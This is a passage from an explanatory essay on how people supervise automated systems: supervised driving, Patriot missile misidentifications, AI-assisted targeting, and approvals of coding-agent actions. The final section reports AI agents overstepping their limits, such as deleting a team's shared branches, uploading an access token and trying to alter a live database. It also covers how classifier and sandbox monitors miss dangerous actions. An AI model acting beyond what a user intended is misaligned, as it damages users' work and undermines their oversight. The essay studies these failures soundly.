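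*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* used a simulator to compare driving a car with supervising one. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. Drivers reacted to hazards significantly later, and closer to a collision, when they supervised the car than when they drove themselves. There was only one isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, and it may have been due to chance, so the delay seems to have come mainly after they had looked.

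### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), researchers working with Volvo examined that delay on a test track. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat behind the wheel for half an hour while the car followed another vehicle. The car made no mistakes, apart from one planned drift out of its lane in the second of the three experiments. Then the vehicle in front swerved around an obstacle, leaving the participant about three seconds to react.

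In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could drive itself the whole way but that they should supervise it anyway. Eleven looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, so there were no collisions.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. Sixteen people read a two-page manual that explained the car's limits and their duty to supervise, and received a warning if they looked away for too long. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, but five of the 16 ran into a rubbish bag in the road. All five had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds, but none had their hands on the wheel. The 11 who avoided the bag had all taken hold of the wheel.

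The remaining 60 people had classroom training about a week beforehand, where they were told explicitly that the car would not brake for certain obstacles. Half also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 (27%) still hit the bag or an inflatable car, compared with 31% of the group that had only read the manual. Across both groups, 21 of 76 people hit an obstacle they were looking at. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) also found that making drivers hold the wheel did not change how they responded, and that only drivers with high trust in the car crashed.

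Several of the five who hit the bag said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with it. They rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with about 3.5 for those who steered away. They gave these ratings after the crash, so some may have been explaining their own inaction. Still, expecting the car to act fits their behaviour better than inattention does. The students in the life-support simulation failed to take in the readings ("looking-but-not-seeing"), but at least some of these drivers saw the bag and wrongly predicted what the car would do.

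The planned drift came 15 minutes before the bag, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. In the life-support simulation, an early failure made people much more careful, but there a red light showed them that their repair was wrong. This car eventually steered back by itself, so drivers may have concluded that it corrected its own mistakes.

The 28% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many drivers would hit a pedestrian in the same circumstances. The participants knew that they were on a test track with a backup safety driver in the car, and some thought that hitting the target would be harmless. As Volvo employees, they may also have trusted a Volvo more than most people would. None of them drove the route manually, so the experiments didn't directly measure how many would have hit the obstacle anyway. The experiments are still evidence against relying on instructions, because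 more than a quarter of the last 60 participants relied on the car to deal with the obstacle even though their training had told them that this could happen.

### Who takes the blame

Soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

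Before the charges came, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, had named this pattern a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built it. Her main examples are older than the Tempe crash, and one is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator, and the readings the operators did have were misleading.

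Elish does not claim that this happens after every accident. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes the news at once and they appear to have had a chance to stop it.

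The Tempe driver fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, in which someone with limited control is blamed, less well than the reactor operators do. She had a clear view, a working brake and probably enough time, and she was breaking a rule she knew, so she was responsible for not watching. The idea better fits how Uber was treated. The company had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, removed the second operator and watched little of the footage, yet only the driver faced charges. Her fault does not reduce the company's, because two parties can each be fully to blame for the same death.

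The case would be harder if the driver, like those on Volvo's track, watched the road as instructed, saw a pedestrian and waited a second too long for the car to brake. A court might well convict that driver. But the experiment makes it predictable that some careful people will make this mistake, so much of the responsibility would lie with whoever gave them the task.

### Monitoring the driver

Many carmakers check whether the driver is paying attention. Early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, did this by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. Such a sensor can detect someone touching the wheel, but not whether they are looking at the road. Drivers interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described forgetting to nudge the wheel during a phone call until the car made them take over. Others accidentally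 switched the system off while trying to show that their hands were on the wheel. In *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024), one driver described using the system "too liberally".

Cameras that track the driver's eyes are a better check. In Volvo's experiments, warnings and fuller instructions together cut the typical share of off-road glances lasting more than two seconds from 11.3% to 7.0%, and eliminated the very long ones. Such a system would probably have caught the driver in Tempe, who looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. It would not have helped the participants who watched the bag until they hit it.

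Carmakers have been slow to adopt strong safeguards. In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rated the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems. It gave 11 of them its lowest rating and none its highest.

The next month, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car-safety regulator, closed a long investigation into Autopilot. It had found 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it or slow down. Driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. The regulator concluded that Tesla's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts through a software update, but the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether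 the update was enough. The crashes show that the failure in Tempe also happens to ordinary owners, but they do not show that Autopilot is more dangerous than driving by hand, because the figures leave out how far people drove with it safely.

Juries have disagreed about Tesla's share of the blame. Two California juries found for the company in 2023. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot had his foot on the accelerator as he reached for a dropped phone, and the car killed a young woman standing by the road. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. A civil jury can divide responsibility this way, but the criminal case in Arizona dealt only with the driver.

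Tesla's message may have encouraged the behaviour that its monitoring was meant to prevent. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying in 2015 that the system was "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. This was much the same instruction given to the Volvo participants who were told that the car could drive itself but that they should supervise it anyway.

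### Removing the supervisor

Elish recounts that Google's engineers, by contrast, decided they could not reasonably solve the handover from car to driver, and changed their project's goal to a car that never needs a driver to take over. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, carries passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat.

In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano published the most detailed safety comparison, covering 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to January of that year. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for the company, though, and the serious-injury rate is based on very few crashes. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths. The United States has a little over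 one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one over the distance studied. Still, a large reduction in injuries is good evidence that these cars are safer than people where they operate, which is the test Zerilli and colleagues set for doing without a human check.

The result applies only to Waymo's cars and routes. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a Waymo rival. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have realised she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service the following year.

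Driverless services still employ people to help with unusual situations. Waymo's cars, for example, can send remote staff a question about a blocked road, but the software keeps control of the car and can reject their advice. The staff answer specific questions as they arrive, so they do not have to watch an uneventful road for hours in case the car makes a mistake.

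## Soldiers who act on a machine's identification

An air-defence crew usually cannot see the aircraft they are about to shoot at, whereas a driver who supervises a car can look through the windscreen. The crew see a symbol that a computer has chosen and displayed on a screen. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down two allied aircraft that the computer had identified as enemy missiles.

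### The Tornado and the Hornet

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them by how they move and whether they answer an electronic challenge called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). A friendly aircraft should reply with a code. The crew see the classifications as icons, according to MIT Technology Review.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the crew of a Patriot missile system shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry's findings. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, covered types from all over the world and were so broad that the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault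 that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired after the aircraft did not reply to the system's IFF challenge.

The crew learned almost nothing new from the silence, because the computer had already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. They had no easy way to get other evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. That mode might have failed too, because the inquiry thought the most likely fault was a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified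 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet for an Iraqi missile. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the battery told a command centre, which also labelled the aircraft a missile. Seconds later another battery made the same identification and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

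The three matching reports were weaker evidence than three independent reports would have been. Two batteries of the same type, following the same aircraft, are likely to make the same mistake, and the command centre had heard from the first battery before it made its own identification. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that soldiers also broke standard launch procedures, so deference may not be the whole explanation. The public summary did not list the procedures they broke.

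### What the inquiries said about trust and training

Hawley (2007) recounts in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. Since all nine missiles were ballistic, the only target these units engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, one of the two friendly aircraft.

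The system could produce this result while misidentifying very few aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of the campaign, so the two fatal misidentifications amount to about one in 20,500 flights. Nearly one in five of the targets the system led crews to engage was friendly, because real missiles were so rare, but a crew who knew only the rate per flight would think the system almost perfect. The figures leave out any false alarms that crews recognised in time to hold their fire, so they don't measure how well crews caught errors.

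The board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That makes sense against a mass missile attack, when crews have no time to examine each target, but it was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the incidents for Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss. Vane was worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team traced that trust to decisions the Army had made years earlier. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and crew training did not include a warning about it. Crews practised routines and learned to trust the system "without question". The Army's inquiry judged Patriot too lethal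 for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". This resembles the currency problem, except that the training programme had neglected the skills.

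Hawley calls the result automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much. His caution seems right, at least for the Tornado. The crew that fired on it had little evidence against the computer's identification and did what the Army had taught them to do, but the Army had test results showing that the computer made such errors. In the life-support experiment, people who had seen the aid fail once became much better at catching its next failure. Patriot crews could have had a similar experience in training if the Army had put the known misclassifications into its simulations.

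More human control also carries the risk that people will reject a correct identification. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. This false override killed far more people than the two Patriot errors combined.

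### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

These incidents show how badly deference can end, but not how common it is or who is most prone to it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both questions with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a guide to its features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they faced ten scenarios with partly hidden aircraft and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The adviser was an AI or a human analyst, and either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice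 and could not change their answer.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. To see how this depended on knowledge of AI, Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. With an AI adviser, the predicted chance of changing an answer rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot are more discerning.

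The fall at the top is less certain than it looks. The published coefficients give a prediction of about 19% at 0.86, the highest score in the sample, and 16% only near a score of 1, which nobody reached. The curve may well have the right shape, since the unadjusted averages also fall beyond the middle of the index, but the evidence comes from few real experts, as only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

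Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training. People who got every practice round right changed their answers about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right and had an AI adviser. The experiment therefore shows who is more likely to follow an AI, but it is weaker evidence about who relies on one too much.

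### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers in 14% of rounds and the public in 23%. To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against visible features. Across all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for a cadet and 18.2% for a member of the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

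Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the matched public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both. The better-tested adviser was no more accurate in this experiment, but the cadets could not know that, and outside a laboratory a testing record is a good reason to trust an adviser.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to keep their own answers. The adjustment for practice scores should account for part of this, but five rounds measure ability only roughly. The public survey also took place three years earlier, and most of its participants were not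 American.

The groups appeared to make the opposite error at similar rates, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably include many people who agreed with the advice. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds cadets completed with an AI adviser (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524), whether or not the advice contradicted their first answer. If the analysis does include all those rounds, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then received correct advice counts as having rejected it, because the cadet had no reason to change the answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether cadets underuse good advice.

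The test could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It also could not show what happens after months of using a system that is nearly always right, since the median cadet finished in 12 minutes.

### Target lists in Gaza

A Patriot crew reacts to something already in the air, whereas officers who approve targets from a list may in principle have hours or days to decide. How long they take in practice is disputed.

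In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the program's identifications were wrong.

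The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press reporting, think the claim that operators had only seconds to review each target was probably incorrect. They think the program's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

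The public evidence does not show which account is right, and each implies a different problem. If the officers' account is accurate, even an alert reviewer would have missed most errors, because confirming that the target is a man does not show whether the machine identified him correctly. If commanders knowingly accepted a certain error rate, the reviewers were carrying out a policy, and automation bias does not describe what happened. If analysts did examine each target independently, the quality of the check depends on their evidence, which the military has not published in enough detail to judge.

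### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US missile hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites the UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths. American planners were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence to recommend and rank targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

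The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding did not settle what part AI had played. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry described outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The commander of US forces in the region said that people kept the final decision over what to strike.

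The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American target database still listed it as military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that was not linked to the database. American doctrine includes a further check on the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone used it here.

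In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials blamed the people who had compiled the intelligence. They said that reviewers would normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike, but would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

Even if they are right about the source of the error, human review may still have failed. If Maven and the reviewers relied on the same record, their agreement added no more assurance than the agreement between the two Patriot batteries did. A reviewer who searched the internet could have found the school's website. The public evidence does not show whether anyone had time to search, or trusted Maven too much to try, so the strike is evidence that the check failed, but not yet evidence of automation bias.

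Software like Maven may also reduce the number of people who could notice an error. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an American corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, although advocates expect greater accuracy. A rise in deaths would not by itself show that Maven was the cause, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

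### A veto without evidence

A crew may have every right to refuse the machine's recommendation and still be unable to use that right well. The earlier formula for supervision shows why. A supervisor with no evidence beyond the machine's output cannot tell its errors from its correct identifications, and so is equally likely to override either. The share of correct outputs they spoil (f) then equals the share of errors they catch (c), and for a machine with error rate e:

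final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)c = e + c(1 − 2e)

If a crew has no information beyond the machine's identification, and the machine is right more than half the time, vetoing more often makes the results worse. Suppose that 18% of a system's hostile identifications are wrong, as among the Patriot engagements, and the crew refuses one in ten. The error rate rises to about 25%. Such a crew does best by firing every time, unless killing a friendly crew is so much worse than letting a missile through that it should never fire at all.

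This is the most severe form of the capacity difficulty, and urging the crew to be more vigilant cannot solve it. Time matters because it lets people gather evidence. In the Tornado's case, waiting would probably have provided some, because the aircraft was about to change course. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, an Army project officer for AI, warns that faster decision cycles leave commanders less time to understand a machine's reasoning. But understanding the reasoning would not have been enough in Minab, because the reviewers needed more recent information about the building.

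Participants in the nine-country experiment changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which hid one of the aircraft's features completely. This fits the idea that people rely on advice more when they cannot check it, though the experiment did not separate the effect of the hidden feature from that of time pressure.

Preparation before an emergency can give a crew with one minute to decide a better basis for refusing to fire. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would let a crew see within seconds that a supposed missile was where a friendly aircraft should be. It also called for better links between air-defence systems and for repairs to the IFF equipment, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly.

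### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, operator training, and controls that trained people can readily understand. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

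The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, and it does not define "appropriate". American officials have defended this as flexibility, since the right amount of control depends on the weapon and the situation. A system that intercepts incoming shells may have to fire before anyone could approve the shot, while a strike on a building can usually wait. But the directive sets no minimum decision time and does not specify what independent evidence an operator must have. It also exempts some human-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review, although supervisors have the least time to check during such attacks.

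The directive covers weapon systems, so software that only recommends targets to planners can fall outside it. The law of war still applies to any resulting strike, and commanders remain responsible for distinguishing civilian from military targets. The oversight duty in the EU's AI Act does not cover this software either, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

A separate political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, names automation bias and urges states to train people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' limits. Patriot crews could have learned about the known misclassifications from such training, but it would not have given the crew that fired on the Tornado a working link to headquarters. Neither the declaration nor the directive addresses whether a person who has only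 an icon to go on and one minute to decide can exercise appropriate judgment.

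## People who approve the actions of AI agents

The crew that fired on the Tornado had only an icon to go on and about a minute to decide. A developer who supervises a coding agent can usually read the exact command it is about to run, look at the code it will affect and take as long as necessary. The main obstacle is usually repetition rather than missing evidence, because the agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day and the right answer is nearly always yes.

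### Where a coding agent stops to ask

A coding agent is a language model with tools for working on a computer. It reads the files relevant to the task and may write a plan for the user to approve. Then it edits files and runs commands, such as tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. It repeats this until it finishes the task or needs help.

Products differ in when the agent must ask for approval. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, could read and search files freely, but until August 2026 its usual default was to ask before running a command or changing a file. Codex, made by OpenAI, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, the agent by default has no network access, can usually touch only the current project, and must ask before going beyond those limits.

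Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, under the old default, to find out why a shop's search page is slow. The agent reads the search code and proposes a plan, and she removes one step and accepts the rest. The agent then asks permission to run the tests, to edit the search file, and to run the tests again. She reads the first few commands word by word, and they all match the plan. Each time she approves, the work moves forward within seconds, and refusing would stop it. By the fortieth prompt, she approves as soon as she recognises the dialog box, without reading the command.

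Late in the afternoon, a programmer tells an AI agent to "clean up old branches", meaning abandoned versions of the code on her own laptop. The agent lists the branches on her team's shared server, selects those whose names match a pattern, and asks to delete them. The command looks much like the earlier ones, and she approves it.

Her approval is invented, but the request and the deletion come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal incident log. In other cases, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls these agents overeager because they pursued the user's goal but went further than the user intended.

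People understandably stop reading the prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that a proper check takes 20 seconds. A developer would spend more than five and a half hours checking for every dangerous command she found. That time is well spent if the command would destroy a week of her team's work, but she has to check prompts every day and may not see any benefit for weeks.

### How often people say yes

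Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. It takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

As with the Spanish police and their risk ratings, the approval rate means little without a baseline. OpenAI built a separate agent to review the requests that Codex makes at the edge of its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent approved 99.1% of them, which boredom cannot explain because the reviewer is not a person. The products and the commands differ, but even a careful person might approve nearly everything.

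An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

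The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might do better on their own projects, though deadlines might also make them do worse. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the growth of complacency that the life-support experiment failed to find, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts with its own classifier. In a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison readily accepted that people tire of confirming commands, but he wanted more independent verification of the company's safety claims.

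Many users had already stopped the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of the company's own users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything.

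Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving its actions. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt it when something goes wrong.

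That would be a change of role, from working with a mixed-initiative system to supervising an autonomous one. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are still watching, so the change need not mean they are careless. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting to begin with. Anthropic adds in *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, that the default setting requires approval for each action, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing the setting to give the agent more independence as they learn what it can do.

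Users reject 39% of the plans an agent shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's goal. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, though, and approving a sensible plan doesn't guarantee that every command under it will be sensible.

### Classifiers and sandboxes in place of prompts

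From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode the agent can read files and edit the project without asking, because the user can undo the edits. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier starts with a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, and anything the filter flags gets a slower examination. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

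In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the slower examination cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that for someone who checks every action carefully, the change is "arguably a regression". It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

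OpenAI's equivalent relies more on the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found safer alternatives to four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

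Three prompts in 10,000 actions are much easier to take seriously than 720, especially when a reviewer has already refused each one. But the user no longer sees the requests that the reviewer wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer let through nearly 10% of invented cases of overeager behaviour. Replacing manual approval with automatic review changes a careless user's mistake from a commission error (accepting a dangerous request) to an omission error (assuming that nothing is wrong because no prompt has appeared).

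Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

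### Twice as many changes to review

Fewer interruptions lead to more finished work, which someone also has to review. Anthropic says that among the teams and businesses that have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can examine before merging. In a December 2025 post on automated code review, OpenAI's Codex team warned that the volume of code "quickly exceeds the limits of thorough human oversight" (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

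*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized business software firm whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study draws on the firm's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
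| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute only part of that rise to AI tools, with a main estimate of a 1.46-fold increase. But reviewers had to handle all the extra work, whatever its cause. The firm had also grown, so the total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers reached 1.5 times its earlier level.

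The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from about 11 to about 99. Reviews with a written comment also increased, from about 39 to 65, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

Meanwhile, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers also did not open bug fixes more often than new features in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

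Review may have remained sound. Automated reviewers may have caught the simple mistakes, leaving people to comment only where needed, and someone who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely. But superficial review would produce the same figures. A reviewer who approves everything keeps the merge rate high, and developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault, so a security hole that nobody finds never appears in the record. As with the clerk's invoices, a collapse in checking can also go unnoticed because the machine makes fewer errors. He and colleagues claim only that their data are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right.

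Studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on how closely people review code written with AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, even though projects merged them faster. Maintainers may review a change more closely when they can see that an agent wrote it.

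When many agents work together, one person may not have time even to read all the messages they send each other. If 100 agents each send 50 messages a day, and each message takes 30 seconds to read, reading a single day's messages would take almost 42 hours.

### Does supervising agents wear down the supervisor?

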